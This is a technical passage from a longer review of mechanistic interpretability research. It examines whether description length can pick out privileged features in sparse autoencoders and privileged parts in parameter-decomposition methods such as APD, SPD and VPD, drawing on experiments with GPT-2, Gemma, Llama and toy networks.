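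Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported that the idea did not carry over to a small transformer (the type of network used for most language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. They had trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on it. Total information did not generally correlate with how interpretable the features seemed, or with sparsity. Dictionaries with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could have a lower total than sparser dictionaries with a higher error. The team went back to inspecting features by hand and checking several simpler statistics.

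That comparison suggests that the total now included the bits needed to correct the error. If so, the total depended on how precisely the team recorded the activations, and a fixed tolerance would avoid the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against one way of adding up the bits than against description length in general. But the synthetic test was also easy, because its data consisted of a fixed number of separate factors, and nobody knows whether this is true of a language model's activations.

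### Eight dictionaries for one layer

Leask and colleagues tested this hope with the eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries mentioned earlier, which all describe layer 8, each twice the size of the one before. They trained them all on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty. The table gives their L0 and mean squared error. The last column gives the upper bound from the MDL-SAE work, L0 × (B + log₂ D), with B = 7 bits for each strength.

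| Entries | L0 | Mean squared error | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

The first doubling lowers the error by 18% and the last by 6%, with no sudden bend in between. Each doubling also adds bits, so no dictionary in the table beats another on both error and bits. An analyst who tolerates an error of 2 would pick 3,072 entries, one who tolerates 1.5 would pick 12,288, and one who tolerates 1.2 would pick 98,304. The bits needed to send the dictionary itself hardly affect the choice, since even the largest dictionary adds less than 2 bits per token when spread over the training data.

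The table doesn't rule out a best size, because it has only one L0 for each size. A smaller dictionary with a higher L0 might reach the same error as a larger one with fewer bits, and one size might then need the fewest bits over a wide range of tolerances. Testing this would require training SAEs with many combinations of size and L0 to the same error, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for handwritten digits.

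### Moving entries between dictionaries

A large dictionary could have lower error because it contains finer versions of the small one's features or because it contains features the small one lacks. Leask and colleagues separated the two with a method they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each entry, so they could add an entry from a large SAE to a small one and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the entry supplies information the small SAE was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the entry duplicates information already in the sum, and they call it a reconstruction latent, which can replace similar entries in the small SAE.

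Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An entry counted as novel if its similarity to every entry in the small SAE was below 0.7. The threshold was 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 entries. They chose both thresholds by looking at which entries lowered the error, so the labels are approximate.

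Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 are novel compared with the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel entries to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The researchers then replaced the remaining entries in groups, swapping similar entries together. By alternating the two steps, they went from 768 entries to 12,288. Adding novel entries raised L0, and swapping groups usually lowered it. The paper's main text reports that swaps reduce the error on average, but an appendix reports that they generally increase it.

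In some groups, one broad entry in the small SAE splits into two narrow ones in the large SAE. In others, one entry from the large SAE resembles several from the small one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had noticed something similar when they followed features for technical writing through dictionaries of increasing size. Features merged as well as split, so they did not form a tree across dictionary sizes.

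The novel latents count against small dictionaries under any criterion that rewards accuracy. The swaps, however, mostly use fewer active entries to express what the small SAE already expressed. A sparsity penalty always favors this reduction, but description length favors it only if the combined features occur together often enough.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to break those combinations down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the vectors in another SAE's dictionary instead of on a network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary, with an average of four meta-latents active for each vector. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into a sum of meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and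 astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It broke an entry for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

They checked whether such decompositions make sense by showing descriptions of the meta-latents to GPT-4o-mini and asking it which of five dictionary entries they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 entries, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the entries of ordinary SAEs of similar size, and replacing them with the nearest entries from those SAEs made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

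However, the meta-SAE recovers only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. Much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from other famous German scientists may lie in the other 45%. The experiment also doesn't show how GPT-2 uses the vector. Later layers might respond to "Einstein" as a whole, in which case it would function as a single unit in the network even though its vector is partly a sum.

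Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a dictionary that is unique, complete and atomic. Small dictionaries are incomplete, large ones are not atomic, and the features change with the size, so no set is unique. This is strong evidence that ordinary SAEs do not find canonical units, but weaker evidence against privileged levels, since a level could belong to a network without its units being atomic. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them by other methods.

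In the meantime they advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Their benchmarks support this. When they used a single dictionary entry to predict properties such as the sentiment of a product review, the effect of size depended on the dataset. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew.

### Why sparsity keeps splitting features

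Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives much of this behaviour from the training objective alone. The paper's idealised SAE minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which cannot be negative, and its dictionary vectors have length 1. Dorrell asks what must be true of the features if no small change can lower this loss.

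One condition concerns pairs of entries. Suppose entry e has an average value of m and is sometimes inactive, and let θ be the angle between its vector and that of entry d. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(fₑ(x) − m) / m

on inputs where d is inactive. If d and e are independent and rarely active, this range runs from −1 to a large positive number, so any angle is allowed. Now let d be "dog" and e be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, so is "labrador", and the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two vectors must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a "dog" entry that is active for all dogs alongside a separate "labrador" entry.

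Training can resolve this in two ways. One is feature splitting, where the dictionary has a separate entry for each breed. The other is absorption, where only the "labrador" entry is active for labradors, and the "dog" entry is active for every other dog. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with a category for "none of the others". Splitting and absorption both follow from the dictionary's training objective, so neither is evidence that the network itself lacks a general concept of dogs.

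The same reasoning shows that this objective sets no natural limit on splitting. If an activation is the sum of two perpendicular dictionary entries of length 1, using both incurs a penalty proportional to 2, while using a single entry of length 1 in the direction of the sum incurs a penalty proportional to √2 ≈ 1.41. With enough entries, the best solution can use one per data point, or one for each direction in which data points lie. Further entries stop helping only when no data point has a remaining error longer than λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, which the analyst sets.

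Measuring bits instead of sparsity removes only part of the problem, because absorption also shortens the description unless the code takes the hierarchy into account. In the earlier example, where 10% of inputs concern animals and 5% concern birds, coding a full "animal" entry and a "bird" entry separately takes 0.755 bits per input, against 0.573 with absorption.

Dorrell checked his condition on an existing SAE for GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of web text used in training, and none on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words is rare in English text, but on French Wikipedia it is active whenever a certain grammatical feature is, so the two form a hierarchy that an optimal dictionary would not contain. Any criterion that averages over inputs,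 not only sparsity, can select different features when the inputs change. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he derived them for an ideal optimiser, so they do not cover everything that a particular SAE design does.

### Do two training runs agree?

If a model has a privileged set of features, any sound method should find the same set each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. They matched each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% of their 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on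 Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others, and many of these had clear explanations.

Earlier results showed more agreement between dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of entries had a close match. Much of the difference comes from the type of SAE. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of feature values agree more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest values. Size also matters, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. If large dictionaries converged on a set of true features, we would expect overlap to rise with size.

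*Position* (2025) urges researchers to prioritise consistency and proposes measuring it by the average correlation between the matched features of two dictionaries. This score could in principle be used to choose a dictionary size, but by itself it would tend to favour small dictionaries. An analyst would again have to decide how much accuracy to give up for more agreement.

Those percentages make the disagreement look more random than it is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries each on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off near 8%. The unstable features were rarer and less important to the network, and they responded more often to punctuation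 and word fragments. Removing a set of them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same space of directions in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time and also found the plane, but divided it up differently in each run. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

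When the same procedure was run on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, though automatic explanations of the remaining features could still score well. So the stable features depend on what the network has learned, which is some of the best evidence that part of a dictionary reflects the network itself. But it doesn't identify a best size, because dictionaries of several sizes could each have their own stable features.

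Better training could presumably remove some of the instability. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a stable dictionary is not enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy while activating different entries on the same input. They prove that the feature values become nearly unique if, among other conditions, the dictionary roughly preserves lengths:

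(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the matrix of dictionary vectors, and z is any list of feature values that uses only entries active on at least one of two observed inputs. A small δ means that entries that occur together are nearly perpendicular. Two variants of the TopK SAE designed with this in mind were more stable and more accurate. But the theorem takes the dictionary size and L0 as given, so it concerns whether the answer is unique once the analyst has chosen a level.

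### Keeping several sizes at once

Another response is to train one dictionary to work at several sizes instead of choosing a single size. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few entries have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so does each longer list that includes them, up to the full dictionary. A broad feature such as "dog" in the shortest list has to work without the narrower features that come later, so it must still cover labradors. Dorrell notes that frustration with splitting and absorption motivated this design and others.

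Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes. A single dictionary must reconstruct each input well from only its few strongest features, and better as more are added. With HierarchicalTopK, 2.8% of features were unstable and 72% were stable, compared with 9.8% and 52% for an ordinary TopK SAE of the same size and L0. HierarchicalTopK explained slightly less of the variance, 87.6% compared with 89.2%.

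This suggests that some of the disagreement between runs comes from requiring a single level, which would count against flat sparsity as the criterion. But a nested dictionary is not evidence that any one of its levels is special, because the analyst still decides where each list ends and how much weight it gets in training. Strict hierarchies may also be too simple, because features merge as well as split when a dictionary grows.

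### Features that form curves

All of this assumes that a network's features are separate, countable directions, but some features vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours along curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. The curves affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

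An SAE can represent a circle with a small group of entries that span the plane containing it, with their values giving the position. It can also use many entries that each cover a short arc, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In practice they found a mixture, with some arcs divided more finely than necessary and others covered several times. They point out that many tilings of the same curve are equally good, which would help to explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

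The number of entries needed to tile a curved feature depends on the error tolerated, so no number is preferred. Suppose that n entries are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and that only one is active at a time, with value 1. The average squared error is then about 3.3/n². A tolerance of 1% of the variance requires 19 entries, and a tolerance of 0.1% requires 58. If the SAE instead gives the position by two coordinates, a stricter tolerance requires more digits but not more parts. Curved features are therefore a problem, under any criterion, for the idea that there is a correct number of directions, but the curve itself could still be a privileged unit. This fits the earlier result for the vision model DINOv3, where blocks of a few vectors gave shorter descriptions than single vectors at both tolerances.

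Tiling could also distort what a large dictionary finds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as a limited stock of entries to be divided among features. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of entries, N. If β is smaller, the number found grows only as

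N^((1+β)/(1+α))

because it pays to keep dividing common curves before starting on rare features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one of their simulations, where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the shapes, and extra entries soon stopped helping. Networks may also divide some curves into patches themselves, which would give splitting a natural end. In Anthropic's 2023 notes, Olah and Batson describe a toy network that seems to do this with features arranged around a circle, but they call the results extremely preliminary.

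In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) build curvature into the features themselves. Each feature is a quadratic function of the activation, so it can pick out an ellipsoid or a similar surface where an ordinary SAE would need many directions. Versions trained with different assumptions about the shapes of features learned different dictionary entries but recovered the same subspace of the activations, much as SAEs with different seeds did for unstable features. Dooms and colleagues see minimum description length as the natural way to measure how complex such features are. They chose quadratic functions partly because the description length can then depend only on the autoencoder's weights, not on the data it runs on.

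## Can description length find the parts of a network in its weights?

Some researchers look for a network's parts in its weights because the weights do the computing, while activations are the results of that computation. A trained network also has only one set of weights, whereas researchers can always add more entries to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that dictionaries can make the explanation of a simple layer long. Suppose a layer only rotates its input. To explain it with dictionaries, an analyst has to describe how each entry for the input affects each entry for the output. Larger dictionaries have more of these connections, so the explanation gets longer even though the layer does the same thing.

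Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for parameter components P₁, …, P_C that add up to it. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. One vector in the space of weights could contain all the adjustments that encode this fact, even though no single neuron or layer corresponds to it. Subtracting that vector from θ should not change the output on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

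There are endlessly many ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues set three criteria. The components should be faithful, which here means they add up to the network's weights. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Any one input should need as few components as possible. Each component should also be simple, which they measure by rank. Multiplying an activation by a rank-one matrix gives a fixed vector, scaled by how far the activation points in one particular direction. A rank-two matrix does this for two independent pairs of directions and adds the results, and so on for higher ranks.

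The criteria conflict. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful, and every input then needs only one component, but that component is as complicated as the network. Splitting the network into individual weights gives very simple components, but each input then needs a huge number of them.

### A code for the parts in use

Braun and colleagues derive this trade-off from MDL. Suppose first that each of the C components is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. For every input, a sender reports how much each component contributed to the output, using α bits per number. If only a few components matter, the sender can report just those, using α bits for each contribution and log₂ C bits to identify the component, as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

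Now suppose that two rank-one components are always in use together. As separate components they take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits. Merged into one component of rank two, they take log₂ C + 2α bits, because one name covers both. In general, the description length for an input x is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank(P_c))

where the sum runs over the components in use on x, and the rank is added up over all the layers that the component touches. The first term rewards using few components, and the second rewards simple ones. A separate penalty keeps the sum of the components close to θ.

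In this formula, α determines the level of description. With α = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, and the shortest description treats the whole network as one component. As α grows, merging components shortens the description less often, until every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues say that α controls the "resolution" of the decomposition. The form of the trade-off follows from the MDL argument, but the analyst has to choose the resolution.

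This formula is hard to minimise because the number of components in use and their ranks change in jumps, so APD approximates it. It runs the network, estimates from gradients how much each component affected the output, and keeps the k components with the largest effects. It then trains the sum of those k to reproduce the network's output. It replaces rank with a smooth penalty on the components' matrices.

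### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose parts they believed they knew. The first compresses five numbers, most of them zero, into two and must then restore the original five. Each column of its weight matrix handles one input, so the five columns are natural parts. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could find at most two parts. APD found all five. The parts it found had almost the same directions as the columns (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. A version with 40 inputs and ten intermediate numbers gave similar results.

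The second network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. For each input xᵢ it should output xᵢ plus the larger of xᵢ and zero. Several neurons contribute to each function, and each neuron contributes to several functions. APD could use up to 130 components and found one for every function. When the researchers removed half of the components at random but kept those for the active inputs, the output changed only slightly. It changed much more when they removed those components too. Some components also partly computed a second function.

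The third network does the same task with its 50 neurons split between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, and these spanned both layers. However, more of the components served two functions than before.

These results depended on k, the average number of components kept per input. In the second network, about one input was active at a time. With k at 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components, and with k at 1, it produced more components that each fully represented two functions. In a toy network, researchers can guess the right k because they know the task, but they would have no such guide in a language model.

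Even in a toy network, the correct division into parts may be unclear. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, applied a new method to the second network. Both APD and the new method found 100 parts in the matrix that feeds the neurons. In the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output, APD found about 100 parts, one for each function, but the new method found 50 rank-one pieces that work together on almost every input and so amount to a single part of rank 50.

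The three researchers had not known which answer to expect. They now think APD was wrong because k was poorly chosen, and they point out that the new decomposition matches the neurons' contributions more closely, which is a good reason to prefer it. Still, the number of parts in one matrix of a small network fell from 100 to one when the same group improved its method. In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey says he hasn't decided whether networks have a true decomposition or whether people just prefer the shortest and simplest explanation.

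### Removing unused parts in any combination

The new method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), does not need k. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which an analyst can later group into full components. A small additional network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

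m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the output. It also penalises high values of g, so that as many subcomponents as possible count as unimportant.

Random removals can miss rare but damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the values of r that change the output most. VPD's training loss has five terms.

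| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most harmful removals found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High importance on each input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | High importance on many inputs | 0.0001 |
| Parameter faithfulness | Difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

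The weights on the terms differ so much partly because the terms are in different units. Any remaining difference between the network's weights and the sum of the subcomponents counts as an extra part with an importance of 0, so the network should work with or without it.

Requiring that unimportant parts be removable in any combination excludes descriptions that are short but unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every input, which gives the right output on that input alone. One more component makes up the difference between the sum of these components and the network's weights. The decomposition is then faithful, in the sense that its components add up to the weights, and each input needs only one component. But the components form a lookup table, which someone could build without examining the network. The decomposition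 fails the requirement because any supposedly unimportant components left in place can interfere with the one that gives the right output.

The same requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a network uses one rank-one part on all texts about pets, and a decomposition replaces it with a part for dogs and a part for cats. If both are full-strength copies of the original, the dog part is enough for a text about dogs. But the cat part is unimportant on that text, so it may be left in place, which doubles the effect. If both copies have half the original strength, every text about pets needs both, so the split increases the number of parts in use. This requirement doesn't apply to an SAE, because an entry that is inactive on an input adds nothing to the reconstruction. So VPD can have a natural limit on splitting that Dorrell's analysis did not find for sparse dictionaries.

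So description length alone does not select the parts. The same was true for sparse autoencoders, where Ayonrinde and colleagues also had to require independent additivity.

A rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when the activation points along its direction and another when the activation points the opposite way. Importance minimality doesn't favor splitting it, because the two resulting subcomponents would be used at least as often in total. The frequency term does favor splitting it, because its penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses, so one subcomponent used on half of all inputs incurs a larger penalty than two subcomponents, each used on a quarter, incur together.

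Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this term mostly by trial and error, but they give an MDL argument for it. Rounding the numbers in a subcomponent causes an error on every input that uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent needs more precise numbers. If the error grows with the square of the rounding, each number in a subcomponent used n times needs about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, much as in Ramírez and Sapiro's code for image dictionaries.

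### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, which hold roughly 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were "alive" at the end, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were in use at each token position.

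This makes the description of a single input much shorter, but not the description of the whole network. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors that together contain 1,536 to 3,840 numbers. All 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights they describe. The 205 in use at one position contain at most 790,000, or under 3% of the number of weights.

The shorter description is also less accurate. The table gives the model's average prediction loss on new text, depending on which subcomponents remain.

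| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 may look small, but the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

Some of the subcomponents do not match the units built into the model. Transformers move information between tokens with attention heads, and researchers usually study each head separately. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every subcomponent that determines where the heads attend was spread across more than one head. One pair, in use on nearly every token, directs several heads towards the most recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while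 removing most other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Individual heads therefore seem to be the wrong units for explaining at least this behaviour.

The importance values are less reliable when tested by a deliberate search for harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 11 in natural units, or 16 in bits, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents makes the predictions much worse than guessing uniformly.

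Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. A network that packs more circuits than neurons into a layer will have many idle circuits that each add a little noise. The noise normally cancels out, but a search could remove every idle circuit that pushes the output one way and keep those that push it the other way. Complete robustness would require counting all of these circuits as important, which would make the description very long. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals someone might realistically want to make. The analyst therefore has another tolerance to choose.

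### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts a layer's output from its input using a sparse list of features, so it can replace the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) with transcoders and compared the results with VPD. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did. This held under three ways of counting parts.

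However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's output. When they also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders were trained with each one receiving the original model's activations as input. Transcoders trained this way increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on activations with these errors did badly when given the original activations. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for the errors of a particular setting.

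VPD's description continues to hold when the setting changes, which is some evidence that it is closer than the transcoders' description to how the model computes. An analyst who compared only sparsity and accuracy in one setting would choose the transcoders.

### Does more room produce more parts?

The strongest evidence for a natural number of parts comes from varying how many subcomponents are available to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 were used at least once per million tokens. (The earlier figure of 9,972 uses a different definition of "alive".) The number used per input and the accuracy also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders with room for about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them.

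Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had seen the same thing on a small scale with SPD. They added a layer to the toy network with five inputs that passes on its two intermediate numbers unchanged. SPD had room for 20 subcomponents in that layer and used two, the minimum needed. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the number of subcomponents used stopped growing with capacity in every model they decomposed.

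Unlike with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an analyst using VPD does not have to choose the number of parts, as long as there is enough capacity. But the four runs apparently all used the same penalty weights, which determine how much accuracy VPD gives up to use fewer parts, much as the sparsity penalty does for an SAE. The test therefore shows that the number of parts is stable when capacity changes, but not whether it is stable when the penalties change.

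The researchers' advice on training suggests that the penalties matter. If the weight on importance minimality is too low, too many subcomponents are in use at once, and if it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly. Too low a weight on frequency minimality tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs. In SPD's toy experiments, a heavy penalty also split the single part of rank 50 into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappeared when they corrected how SPD handled values of g below zero, so the splitting is weaker evidence of a general problem.

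A more informative test would vary the penalties over a wide range and plot the number of living subcomponents. If the number stayed near 6,500 while accuracy changed noticeably, there would be a good case for a privileged level. If it rose steadily, 6,500 would just be a result of the particular penalties chosen.

VPD can also find different parts from run to run, even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their random seed, matching each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the vectors that subcomponents write and 0.52 for the directions they read. It was only 0.13 before training, so the runs partly agree. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower, at 0.44 and 0.35 for the two types tested. Transcoders trained on each layer's output scored higher, at 0.81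 and 0.61.

These figures make another piece of evidence against splitting harder to interpret. In the smallest VPD run, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one close match in the largest run, while 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one in a large transcoder. A close match required a similarity above 0.5, which is around the average for the best matches between VPD runs. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no close match, which would make splitting hard to detect.

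Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network might have a space of equally good decompositions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also notes that a weight matrix usually has many decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which parts the model uses on real data. Its method decomposes weights and activations together, so each component must read or write identifiable features. This may rule out some decompositions, but it could also bring back the problem of choosing a level for the features.

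*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids learned decompositions by studying models trained to have mostly zero weights. The few remaining weights can serve as the parts, so researchers need not ask whether a decomposition reflects the model or the objective used to find it. But this works only for models trained this way, and individual weights in ordinary models are much harder to interpret.

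### When to merge two parts

VPD's subcomponents each have rank one and belong to a single matrix, because the method builds them that way. To find larger parts, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by description length. If there are k groups and group i is in use on sᵢ inputs, the total is

Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group. A group counts as in use whenever any of its members is. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the description most. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

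The rule for a single merge follows from counting inputs. Take two subcomponents that are each in use on s inputs, and let c be the chance that one is in use given that the other is. Kept separate, they contribute

2s × (log₂ k + α).

Both are in use on cs inputs, so at least one is in use on s(2 − c). If k is large, merging them barely changes log₂ k, and the merged group contributes

s(2 − c) × (log₂ k + 2α).

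The second amount is smaller when

α < [c / (1 − c)] × log₂(k) / 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues state this rule. Their printed formula for the effect of a merge uses a symbol that they had defined as the number of inputs on which both groups are in use. With that definition, the formula would make every merge look worthwhile. The rule follows only if the symbol means the number of inputs on which either group is in use.

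With k = 10,000, merging two subcomponents that coincide half the time (c = 0.5) shortens the description if α is below about 6.6 and lengthens it if α is higher. The threshold is about 60 at c = 0.9 and about 0.7 at c = 0.1.

The right value of α depends on what it measures. In the derivation of APD, it is the number of bits needed to report how much a component contributed. At 7 bits, which would be a reasonable precision, two subcomponents would merge if they coincide slightly more than half the time. Bushnaq and colleagues instead justify the term by the number of bits needed to send the numbers inside each subcomponent to someone who wants to understand a single input. The smallest subcomponents contain 1,536 numbers, which at 7 bits each would make α about 10,750. Two subcomponents would then merge only if they coincide more than 99.9% of the time. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues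 treat α as a setting to adjust, and they say they did not tune it carefully.

The rule also leaves out a small saving that can matter for rare subcomponents. Each merge reduces k by one, which slightly shortens the name of every other group. With 10,000 groups and 205 in use per position, this saves about 0.03 bits per position. At α = 6.6, that is enough to justify merging two subcomponents that are never used together, provided each is used on fewer than about one position in 450. Such merges are justified because the code gives every group a name of the same length. If common groups had shorter names, as in Shannon's codes, merging two equally common subcomponents that are never used together would be justified only for α below about 1.

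The method also depends on parts being used at different times. A reply in the comments on the forum post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer that are all used on every token. Description length gives no reason to separate them either, since one name could cover them all.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the grouping in their analysis, because the individual subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret. Their main results for the language model therefore describe rank-one subcomponents, a level set by the method's design rather than chosen using MDL.

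### Simplicity and variable resolution

The remaining difficulty is how to measure simplicity. Rank depends on how a network is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues point out that a network that spreads a computation over several layers may have a higher total rank than one that performs essentially the same computation in a single layer. They would prefer a measure that depends only on the computation. In the AXRP interview, Sharkey calls rank a fairly reasonable measure but says the team is "not fully happy" with it.

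Bushnaq and colleagues add that a short list of weights does not guarantee a short description of what the network does with them. Two subcomponents may each be simple but interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through a neuron. The researchers ultimately want a short description of the whole computation, and they treat the description length of the parameters in use as a proxy for its length. They acknowledge that they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they call this an open problem.

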